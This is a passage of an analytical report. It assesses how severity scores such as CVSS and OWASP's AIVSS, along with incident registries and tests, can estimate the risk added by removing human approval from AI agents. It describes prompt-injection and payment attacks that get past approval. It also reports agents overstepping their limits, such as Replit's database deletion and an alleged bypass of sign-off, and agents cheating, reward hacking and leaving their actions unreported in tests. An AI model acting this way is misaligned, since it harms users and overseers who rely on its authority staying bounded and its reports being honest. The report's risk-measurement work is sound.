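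NIST, which runs that database, replied that its analysts train for several months and that someone double-checks every score. These practices could well help. In the survey, people who had taken FIRST's courses did no better than the rest, but only about a dozen had taken one, so the result is weak evidence about months of supervised practice. Version 4.0 may also help because it drops Scope, but the survey didn't test this because it covered version 3.1.

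### EPSS and SSVC

Two newer systems address these objections in different ways. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates it daily from data such as the flaw's age, the vendor, online mentions and whether attack code is public.

EPSS is trained on records of past exploitation, which answers the objection that the numbers have no empirical basis. It also answers the objection about ranked categories, because it produces a probability, which people can multiply by a loss. It needs no assessor, but CVSS ratings are among its inputs, so some of the disagreement between CVSS assessors still affects its estimates. It only partly answers the severity objection, because it estimates likelihood but not impact. A similar system for agents would estimate the base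 rate and would need a comparable record of past failures.

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives up on a number altogether. It is a decision tree, and CISA's version asks four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is there a public demonstration of how to?
2. Can an attacker automate the attack?
3. Would the attacker gain partial or total control?
4. How much would an attack affect the organisation's mission and the public's well-being?

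The answers lead to one of four labels, from "Track" (patching on the normal schedule) to "Act" (patching as soon as possible and telling the leadership). SSVC avoids arithmetic on categories and addresses the severity objection by including questions about exploitation and the organisation's own circumstances. Experts still choose the branches, but an organisation can see and change them. SSVC does not resolve the objection that assessors disagree, because they can still answer the questions differently.

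A team could build a similar decision tree for approval steps, with questions about whether an action is reversible and whether it affects anyone outside the company. The tree would help them decide which approvals to keep, but it wouldn't measure how much risk they had added by removing the others.

### Four systems on the same flaws

Koscinski and colleagues scored the 600 Microsoft flaws with CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, which combines a model's analysis of the flaw's description with the product's history of exploitation. After the researchers sorted the scores into bands, any two systems agreed about as much as they would by chance. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. CVSS also gave many flaws the same score, so its top 20, with ties included, contained 198 flaws.

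Much of this disagreement is to be expected. A severe flaw that nobody exploits should score high on CVSS and low on EPSS. Sorting both scores into bands of equal width and comparing the bands exaggerates the disagreement, because most probabilities of exploitation are small.

SSVC's results depended heavily on the organisation. The researchers could not know how important each system was to its owner, so they calculated SSVC three times, with different assumptions about the impact on mission and well-being. All 13 known exploited flaws were labelled "Act" when the assumed impact was high, and none were when it was low. SSVC is meant to reflect an organisation's circumstances, so its labels should vary with them, although the researchers count this variation against it.

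EPSS appears to have done poorly in the test. Of 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue, only 19.9% had reached an EPSS probability of 50% or more before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score. CVSS, by contrast, gave 12 of the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws a score of 7 or higher.

The missing scores are a weakness, but the low scores may not be. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a 2% chance each and attackers exploit 20 of them, its forecasts are exactly right, even though every exploited flaw scored only 2%. Checking a forecast also requires counting the flaws that attackers didn't exploit, and the catalogue lists only the ones they did. CVSS's apparent success is also less impressive because it scored more than half of all the flaws that high.

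### CVSS and the US database in 2026

The National Vulnerability Database, where many organisations get their scores, can no longer keep up with new flaws. NIST's analysts used to score every publicly listed flaw themselves. A contract lapsed in February 2024, and according to the inspector general the backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. In May 2026 the inspector general projected just over 60,000 new flaws for the year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November.

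On 15 April, NIST (2026) began adding details promptly only for priority flaws and took most of the old backlog off its schedule. It also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the submitter has already supplied one. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations that submit flaws were supplying scores.

That saves work, but it removes a second opinion, and the submitter is often the company that made the product. The vendor may know more than an outside analyst, but it may also rate its own flaws as less severe than they are. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend Micro, Inc* (2025) records a case where Trend Micro, a security company, said an attacker would need some existing privileges and NIST's analyst found the attacker needed none. Under the new policy, NIST would not normally produce the second rating unless someone asked for it.

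The US government is moving towards prioritising software flaws by risk, but it still uses CVSS daily. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 tells federal agencies to prioritise security updates by risk and stresses the catalogue of known exploited flaws, according to a CISA notice that TripleHelix (2026) reposted in *Alert CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*. CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) still sorted new flaws by CVSS severity. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database, and it took comments until 13 October. One of its questions was whether today's severity scoring systems are still sufficient, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026).

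## Severity scores made for AI agents

CVSS has no rating for an approver, but the newer AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), made for AI agents, does. AIVSS, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. One of its ten ratings covers whether a person approves the agent's actions, so a team could recalculate the score without the approval step and treat the increase as the added risk. But the increase is usually small, and the score changes far more if the team counts the same approval step as a mitigation.

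Version 0.5 of AIVSS came out on 30 July 2025, according to TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025). Huang announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). This version has a new formula and incorporates more than 1,000 public comments on the earlier version.

### How AIVSS produces a score

An assessor scores the flaw with version 4.0 of CVSS, then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. A rating of 0.5 means the agent has the trait in a limited form.

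| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human is always in the loop | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools, or none | Broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain-language prompts drive its actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Actions vary widely, with weak guardrails |
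| Opacity | Full, traceable logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can alter its tools or write and run code |

Two formulas turn the ratings into a score:

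**uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier**

**AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor**

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The threat multiplier defaults to 0.97 and the mitigation factor to 1.00. AIVSS rounds the result to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

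In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker feeds malicious instructions to an agent that anyone on the internet can reach, and the agent uses its code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factors add up to 9. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.52, so the final score is 9.9.

### What removing approval adds to the score

Removing the human approver from an agent that works on production systems moves Autonomy from 0 to 1. With the default values, that adds 0.097 × (10 − CVSS score) to the severity score. The increase is 0.485 points for a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 and 0.058 points for a flaw with a score of 9.4. In the tool-misuse example, the severity score is 9.87 with a human approving every action and 9.92 without one, and both round to 9.9.

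Removing human approval adds less to the score when the flaw is more severe. In OWASP's mildest example, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The CVSS score there is 2.1, so going from full approval to none adds 0.77 points, about 13 times as much as in the example where malware spreads through a company. An expected-loss calculation would normally give a larger increase for the more severe flaw.

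OWASP warns that the steps on the scale aren't equal, so a point near the top may represent more harm than one lower down. But as with CVSS, nobody knows how much harm a point represents.

The autonomy rating also considers only human approval. An agent in Claude Code's auto mode can change a production system without a person's approval, so it rates 1, the same as an agent in bypass mode. If a team replaces its human approver with an automated reviewer, only the mitigation factor can account for that reviewer.

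### The same approval step as a mitigation

A human approval step could also qualify as a mitigation. OWASP defines a strong mitigation as effective, validated and consistently enforceable. Where applicable, it must also block the action if the mitigation itself fails. A well-tested approval step arguably fits this definition if it blocks the action when nobody answers the approval request. Elsewhere, the document groups human oversight with limits on autonomy and tools, which suggests that approval belongs under Autonomy. However, the scoring rules don't prevent an assessor from counting it as a mitigation, or in both places.

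If the assessor rates human approval as a strong mitigation, the tool-misuse score falls from 9.9 (critical) to 6.6 (medium), whether or not they also set Autonomy to 0.

The table shows recalculated scores for all ten of OWASP's examples. In one column, Autonomy is set to 0. In the last column, Autonomy is unchanged and approval counts as a strong mitigation.

| Example | CVSS | AIVSS as published | Approval under Autonomy | Approval as strong mitigation |
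|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
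| Untraceability | 5.3 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

When approval is scored under Autonomy, it changes the severity band of only two of the ten flaws. It lowers critical systems interaction, where false data leads an agent to shut off a city's water, from critical to high, and goal manipulation from high to medium. When approval is scored as a strong mitigation instead, all ten flaws become medium. Once an assessor accepts that a flaw has a strong mitigation, it can't score above 6.7, because the maximum score of 10 is multiplied by 0.67.

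The factor also lets approval lower the score by at most a third, even if the approver stops every harmful action. OWASP justifies this limit by saying that no mitigation can fully remove the risk from an agent's own capabilities. But the factor multiplies the whole score, including the part from CVSS, so it can push the result well below the CVSS score, which is supposed to be the floor.

This ambiguity matters because OWASP wants companies to use the scores, together with judgment, when deciding whether an agent needs human-in-the-loop safeguards before release. A committee that looks at the Autonomy column could conclude that approval makes almost no difference to malware, while one that counts approval as mitigation could conclude that it turns a critical flaw into a medium one.

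*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a different score for agents, and that score has a similar problem. Its autonomy scale is finer than the one in AIVSS. At level 1, every action needs explicit approval. At level 2, actions go ahead after a timeout unless a person intervenes, and at level 5, nobody reviews individual actions. But its separate impact scale gives the top rating to an agent that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation, so removing one approval step could raise both ratings.

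### The averaging formula in version 0.5

OWASP's version 0.5 had no mitigation factor in its formula, and it averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the factors:

**AIVSS score = (CVSS score + sum of factors) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier**

At the usual multiplier of 0.97, moving Autonomy from 0 to 1 adds 0.485 to every flaw's score. The tool-misuse example scored 8.7, and full human approval would have lowered it to 8.2. A flat increase is easier to explain than one that shrinks as flaws get worse, but like CVSS's reduction for user interaction, it does not depend on what is at stake.

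Averaging also lowered the scores of severe flaws in agents with few of the ten traits. In the supply-chain example, an attacker plants code in a software library and takes over any machine that runs it. The CVSS score was 9.3, the factors added up to 1, and the average was 5.0, or medium. Version 0.8 avoids this by adding the uplift to the CVSS score.

### What the score leaves out

Like CVSS, AIVSS doesn't include the approver's catch rate, so an agent gets an Autonomy rating of 0 whether its approver is careful or careless. Removing the approver also raises the score by the same amount whether or not an automated reviewer would have caught the same mistakes.

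*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Google's protocol for agent payments that succeeds despite human approval. A user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A malicious merchant induces the agent to request an $80 limit, and the model that should flag the discrepancy fails to do so. The approval screen shows the $80 limit and presents the extra as headroom for checkout. The user approves the higher limit, and the merchant charges $80.

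The scores also omit the number and speed of an agent's actions. An agent that proposes 100,000 actions a month gets the same score as one that proposes 100, although the first has a thousand times as many chances to go wrong.

None of the ten factors covers reversibility. In version 0.5, OWASP suggested reporting CVSS's Recovery rating alongside the score, but the rating doesn't change the score. Some newer scores do include reversibility. *SkillVetBench* (2026) rates "skills", which are packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. One of its five dimensions is whether the skill's effects can be undone. This dimension has a weight of 1.5, while three of the others have a weight of 2. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) judges irreversibility from the verbs in a skill's description and the type of web request it makes.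 This method is quick, but it probably can't distinguish a company that keeps backups from one that doesn't.

AIVSS also works poorly for ordinary accidents, because it needs a CVSS score and CVSS assumes an attacker. The developer's migration involves no attacker, only a legitimate command aimed at the wrong database. OWASP lists accidents among its risks, including an agent that interprets "clear cache" as an instruction to delete the root directory. But to score one, an assessor would have to decide how close a nonexistent attacker must get and what access they need.

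### Using the score only for ranking

OWASP would object to much of this arithmetic. It says the score is for deciding which flaws to fix first, and that for this purpose users should go by severity bands and treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. It also tells users not to average scores. It calls the 0.67 floor provisional and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

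As with CVSS, this defence is reasonable for a ranking tool. The defence also means that a team shouldn't subtract one score from another to get the risk added by removing approval. The list of factors is still useful because it prompts a security team to ask about memory and changing identities, which CVSS doesn't cover.

Even as a ranking, the bands do little to separate the examples. Version 0.8 rates seven of the ten examples critical and three high, whereas version 0.5 rated four high, five medium and one low. If a team follows the advice to ignore decimals, approval under Autonomy makes no difference in eight of the ten examples.

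OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025 and describes the results as an outside check on the framework. The contributors ranked goal manipulation among the three most severe risks, but the example for that risk has the lowest score of the ten. They ranked cascading failures near the bottom, but the example for that risk scores 9.4. The survey therefore gives little support to the scores, although both rankings could be right, because the contributors rated whole categories and each example is a single scenario.

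### Whether two assessors would agree

OWASP's document doesn't report any test of whether different assessors reach the same AIVSS score, but its two versions give some indication because they score nearly the same ten scenarios. In the supply-chain example, the factors added up to 1 in version 0.5 and 6.5 in version 0.8. Version 0.5 explained that the agent was merely the victim, so its capabilities hardly made the attack worse. Version 0.8 gives the maximum score to autonomy, tools, opacity and three other factors. For goal manipulation, the total rose from 4 to 6.5. With the old total, the new formula would give 5.2 (medium) instead of 7.1 (high).

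Some of these changes may be improvements, since the project had rewritten its scoring guidance and replaced one of the ten factors. But if the people who designed the factors can move a total from 1 to 6.5, two companies could easily disagree by as much.

Aviv and colleagues asked eight experts to rescore some of their payment threats with version 0.5. The researchers assumed that none of the threats were mitigated, so their study can't show whether assessors would agree on how to score approval as a mitigation. They also added their own rules for rating non-determinism and self-modification, so they tested a stricter method than the published one.

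*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) covers a task closer to rating a mitigation, in which two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating 60% of the time and were within one level 96.7% of the time. The paper argues that one-level differences have little effect on its results, but they would matter a lot in AIVSS, where one level moves the tool-misuse example from 9.9 to 8.2, or from 8.2 to 6.6, and each move changes the band. Some of the ambiguity came from controls that were documented but not enforced. Assessors could disagree in the same way about a written policy that a human approves every deployment, if everyone knows that people click through the prompts.

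### The Agentic Impact Level

OWASP is also working on a decision-tree approach to use alongside the score, based on SSVC. One part of it is a draft rating from CERT/CC, the security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that developed SSVC. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* places an agent in one of three classes, "copilot", "specialist" or "prime mover", using three questions:

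1. How much can the agent do by itself? (constrained, capable or high leverage)
2. How far does it respond to its surroundings? (isolated, connected or pervasive)
3. How well can people predict and check what it does? (verifiable, uncertain or opaque)

A table assigns a class to each of the 27 combinations of answers, so no calculation is needed. The first question accounts for supervision: a "capable" agent works under supervision, while a "high leverage" agent works with very little. Moving from capable to high leverage changes the class in five of the nine combinations of the other two answers. An agent that is "connected" and "uncertain", which fairly describes most coding agents, is classed as a specialist either way.

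The rating applies to a whole system, and CERT/CC recommends revisiting it at major updates, so it is too coarse for a decision about one approval step. An agent could stop asking for approval before it edits files, or before it makes payments, and stay in the same class in either case. The definition of a copilot also requires both human oversight and no right to run code. An agent that runs code therefore doesn't fit the definition, even if a developer approves every command.

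### Detection ratings and controllability

Older engineering methods directly rate the chance of stopping harm. One is failure mode and effects analysis, which manufacturers use to work out how a product or process could fail. In its traditional form, engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and detection, then multiply the three ratings. A detection rating of 1 means existing checks will almost certainly catch the problem, and a 10 means they have no real chance of catching it. The US car industry's 2008 manual gives visual inspection by a worker a detection rating of 7 or 8.

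If a human approver is the only check and has a detection rating of 8, removing the approver raises that rating to 10 and the product by 25%. For a failure with an occurrence rating of 3, the product rises from 192 to 240 if severity is 8, and from 48 to 60 if severity is 2. Removal therefore adds more to the product when the failure is more severe, whereas in AIVSS it adds less to the score.

The method still multiplies ranked categories, so the objection to the arithmetic in CVSS applies here too. The industry's 2019 handbook replaced the multiplication with a lookup table. The 2008 manual based the detection rating on the best check available, so if an automated reviewer rates better than the human, removing the human doesn't change the rating. In effect, the method assumes that the human catches nothing the reviewer misses.

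ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, comes closer to a catch rate. Its controllability rating depends on how many drivers, or other people nearby, could avoid harm when a system fails. The best of its three main classes means at least 99% of them could, the next means at least 90%, and the worst means fewer than 90%. Engineers combine this rating with the severity of the harm and how often the driving situation arises to decide how strict the safety requirements should be, from A to D, the strictest. For the most severe faults in the most common situations, the three classes lead to B, C and D respectively.

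The standard's guidance also describes how to test controllability. If 20 out of 20 test drivers avoid the accident, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 85% of drivers would. A team could run a similar test by putting a harmful migration among the routine prompts that 20 developers see in an afternoon. But a driver usually feels that something is wrong with the car, while an approver may see a normal command. The cut-offs would also need to change, because the human in the worked example, who catches 60% of harmful actions, falls into the same class as having no approver.

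## Incident records and how often agents go wrong

The severity scores don't measure how often agents try to do something harmful, which is the base rate in the formula for marginal risk. Incident records seem like a natural source for this rate because they describe real agents and real losses. Some also note how closely a person was supervising. If less supervised agents cause more of the recorded harm, the difference might show how much harm approval prevents.

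### How the Agent Incident Registry works

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates, which fell to 487 after they merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a working link and a quotation that establishes what happened. The team excluded another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source for them.

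Each record has a label for whether anyone suffered real harm. A researcher's demonstration that an attack works on a live product counts as harmful only if it affected a real party. Another label is for how the event became public: an attack in the field, an accident with no attacker, a responsibly reported flaw, or a research demonstration.

The registry also sorts events into four levels of autonomy. An "assistant" acts within an exchange the user started. An "approval-gated" agent must get explicit confirmation for a consequential action. A "semi-autonomous" agent takes several such actions without separate approval, within a task a user gave it. A "fully autonomous" agent keeps running with no person checking at the time.

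One person assigned or settled the labels. A second person then checked every record but could see the existing labels, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would agree. The team says the agent's role in the event was debatable in 113 of the records.

### The Replit deletion as a record

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a company founder's live database during a code freeze. The founder had repeatedly told it not to change anything. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete, and the agent reported that it had acted "without permission".

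In the registry, this is a semi-autonomous event because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one but was still working on a task the founder had delegated. It counts as real harm because the founder lost data, and as an accident because there was no attacker.

In June 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot: a crafted email could make it leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything in the email. The registry classes Copilot as an assistant in this case because the user had started the exchange, and it counts no real harm because nobody documented a customer who lost data.

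The Replit record describes well what can happen without an approval step, but it can't show what one would have prevented. The founder had already forbidden all changes, and would surely have refused a prompt that stated the database would be deleted. But if the prompt had shown only a command, it might have been as hard to judge as the name-field migration.

### More harm at higher autonomy

A generative AI system took the action in 336 of the 487 records, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. The table splits them by autonomy, using Kumar and colleagues' published counts.

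| Level of autonomy | Records | From attacks or accidents in the field | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

Taken at face value, the last column suggests that removing approval triples the chance of harm and that full autonomy multiplies it by almost seven.

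But the column before it rises in nearly the same way. People usually hear about an attack or accident because it hurt somebody, while researchers usually report a flaw before it hurts anyone. Across the full catalogue, 179 of the 202 field records involved real harm, compared with 5 of the 285 reported flaws and demonstrations. The share of harmful records in each group therefore mostly reflects where its records came from. Only two of the 25 records for approval-gated agents came from the field, and the rest were reported flaws or demonstrations.

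The pattern disappears when only the field records are counted. Real harm occurred in 6 of 7 records for assistants, 2 of 2 for approval-gated agents, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous agents and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents.

Kumar and colleagues also reweighted the full catalogue to give every group the same mix of sources. For each group, they multiplied the harmful share within each of the four source classes by that class's share of the catalogue, then added up the results. The reweighted harmful share is 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated agents, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

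These figures don't show that autonomy is harmless, either. The 41% depends on only three field records of agents that needed human approval, and all three records involved harm. If any one of them had been a near miss, the figure would have been 32% or lower.

The overall share of records with real harm, 24%, depends just as much on who publishes the records. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with real harm. Without that site the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

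Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. The company would benefit from a chart showing harm rising with autonomy, so the team's warning not to interpret the numbers that way counts in the paper's favour. The conflict of interest could still have affected which events the team looked for and how it labelled them.

### The missing denominator

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of actions or hours of use, so the share of records that involve harm would not be a rate even if every group had identical sources.

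The registry has 40 records of harm by semi-autonomous agents and 2 by approval-gated ones. If semi-autonomous agents carried out 20 times as many actions over those years, both kinds had the same number of records per action. If they carried out 200 times as many, approval-gated agents had ten times as many records per action. The registry doesn't count actions, so its records are consistent with either case. Aviation has the same difficulty. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA runs a voluntary system for reporting safety problems and states that the reports can't be used to estimate how frequent a problem is.

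Incident databases also miss the harmful actions that human approval stops, because people seldom report a safeguard that worked. In the earlier worked example, a human approver with no automated reviewer stops 60 of the 100 harmful actions each month. A database could record at most the other 40, and each would look like a failure of approval.

The autonomy labels make this worse because they are based on what the agent did in the incident, not on how its maker advertised it. Suppose an agent was supposed to ask before deleting a database but bypassed the approval prompt. Because it acted without approval, the rules suggest labeling it semi-autonomous. A failure of the approval step would then be counted as an incident involving an agent that had no such step.

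The registry can't supply the loss in the formula either. It has fields for reversibility and for bands of financial loss, but too few sources gave this information for either field to be usable. The Replit deletion therefore counts as one harmful record whether or not anyone recovered the data, and an attack on thousands of people can also count as one. The agent's level of tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources don't report how the safeguards performed.

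The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases that all involve an attacker hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The registry contains 92 accidents with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. A team that tested its approval steps only against attacks would miss accidents of this kind, such as the developer's migration.

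### Other collections

Wang and colleagues based their November 2026 taxonomy on two older databases that cover all kinds of AI. From 3,754 entries, they kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent had failed the people who used or encountered it. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, such as an agent going beyond what its user thought they had delegated, or a user having no chance to intervene in time. All 12 kinds occurred at both low and high autonomy.

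Supervision could still make a difference, because a kind of failure can appear in both groups and be a hundred times more common in one of them. The two groups also don't separate agents that need approval from agents that don't, because "high autonomy" covers every case in which the agent takes the lead, including those where a person approves what it proposes. Wang and colleagues explain that incident reports rarely record approval requirements consistently enough to divide the cases more finely.

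In the incident records, the form of a failure changes with autonomy. The high-autonomy incidents include harm to people who had never used the agent and actions that nobody could undo. This is some reason to expect larger losses per incident when agents act alone, but it isn't enough to estimate how much larger.

Even the count of incidents is uncertain. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the entries their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed around 230 incidents, or about a quarter of all the relevant ones in the two databases.

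People can also disagree about whether an agent caused an incident. Wang and colleagues include a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service in 2025, in which they say Amazon's agent Kiro bypassed a required two-person sign-off. Amazon disputes this. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, the company blamed a misconfigured role and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. If Wang and colleagues are right, the outage is a rare public example of an agent getting past an approval step, but on Amazon's account it provides little evidence about agents.

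Larger collections don't solve the problem. The proportion of serious cases in each collection depends first on which incidents it accepts. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports from users, which a model labelled and nobody verified. It rates 3.4% of them as irreversible or critical and 41% as doing no real damage. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has only 44 cases, chosen because the agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Wang and colleagues included only incidents with an actual failure or harm.

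Some figures use firms as the denominator, but estimating how often agents go wrong requires a rate per action. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a survey figure of this kind. Suppose a firm notices every case of overreach. If its agents overreach once in 100 actions, it has a 65% chance of seeing at least one case after about 105 actions. If they overreach once in 100,000, it has the same chance after about 105,000. The survey result is compatible with both rates.

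Similarly, Daniel Vaughan (2026) summarises a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which agent-initiated overreach accounts for 10.2% of misalignment episodes. Because this is a share of episodes, it would stay the same if every type of misalignment happened twice as often.

### Counting ordinary use

Only someone who can see the traffic can count what agents do in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the interface that other companies use to build on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

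The word "appeared" matters because Claude assigned these labels from the instructions and conversation around each call. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they validated the labels on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported one who wasn't there. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound. Claude could also miss human involvement, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work where Claude can't see it.

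Human involvement is also a much broader category than approval. It includes someone who steers an agent through a conversation, even if the agent never waits for permission.

The study helps explain why a simple comparison of supervised and unsupervised agents would be misleading. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Unsupervised agents are therefore doing harder work, and might go wrong more often for that reason alone. Their users also differ in experience. In Claude Code, people who had used it 750 times approved everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the share for new users.

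The 0.8% figure is probably the most useful one for estimating marginal risk. At that rate, about 800 of the 100,000 actions that the agent in the worked example takes each month would be irreversible. But the published shares are separate averages, so they don't show how many of the irreversible actions had a person involved. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where one task can involve a long series of small edits. An agent that answers customers' emails could easily have a far higher share of irreversible actions.

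In the study, Claude scored each tool call's risk from 1 to 10. These scores are judgments about what could go wrong, not counts of actual harm, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests and not real work. Dividing the registry's incidents by Anthropic's tool calls wouldn't give a meaningful incident rate, because the registry covers agents from many companies and Anthropic sampled only its own traffic. The data also end in early 2026, before Claude Code replaced approval prompts with auto mode by default, so the shares may be out of date.

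### Overreach and cheating in tests

In a test, researchers choose the number of runs and can see what happens in each one, so they can calculate how often incidents occur. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured overreach this way in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The team, mostly from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, created 286 tasks by varying 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

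Each task has a written description of what the user asked for, what would count as finishing, and which actions would go too far. In one task, the user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum, but posting the user's code there would be overreach. The test environment leaves the forbidden action technically possible, and a simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

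Four models, each with two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, produced 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of them, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. A model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with it about overreach in 97. Because the environment doesn't block the agents, these results avoid the selection problem, in which actions that passed human review don't show how an agent would behave without that review.

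However, 19.2% is the share of runs with overreach, and each run could last up to 35 turns, so it is not a base rate for individual actions. If a typical run had 20 actions and each overreaching run had one bad action, about 1% of actions would be overreach. Some overreach is also harmless, such as reacting to the user's own pull request without being asked. Tasks of that kind produced more than a third of the overreach. In about 12% of all runs, the agent did something unauthorised that would have caused direct harm outside the test.

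Agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The lower rate may not be an effect of seeking approval, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask. They did so in about a third of runs, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. The simulated user also had instructions to refuse every overreaching proposal and never tired of answering. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people are needed before anyone attributes the difference to asking.

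At the start of December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

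Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. For the behaviour this test covers, switching from the worst of these models to the best would prevent about 99% of the cheating, while the human approver in the worked example catches 60% of harmful actions. A yes-or-no result doesn't show these differences. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cyber tasks, but a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs and one that cheats in 62.8% would both count as having cheated.

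### From test rates to real use

Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of the four models in their study had an average overreach rate above 23.7%. The two tests measure somewhat different behaviour, so their results don't contradict each other, but a team using Gemini 3.8 Flash would get a very different base rate depending on which test it picked.

Small changes in circumstances can greatly change how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. A rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be badly wrong for a team.

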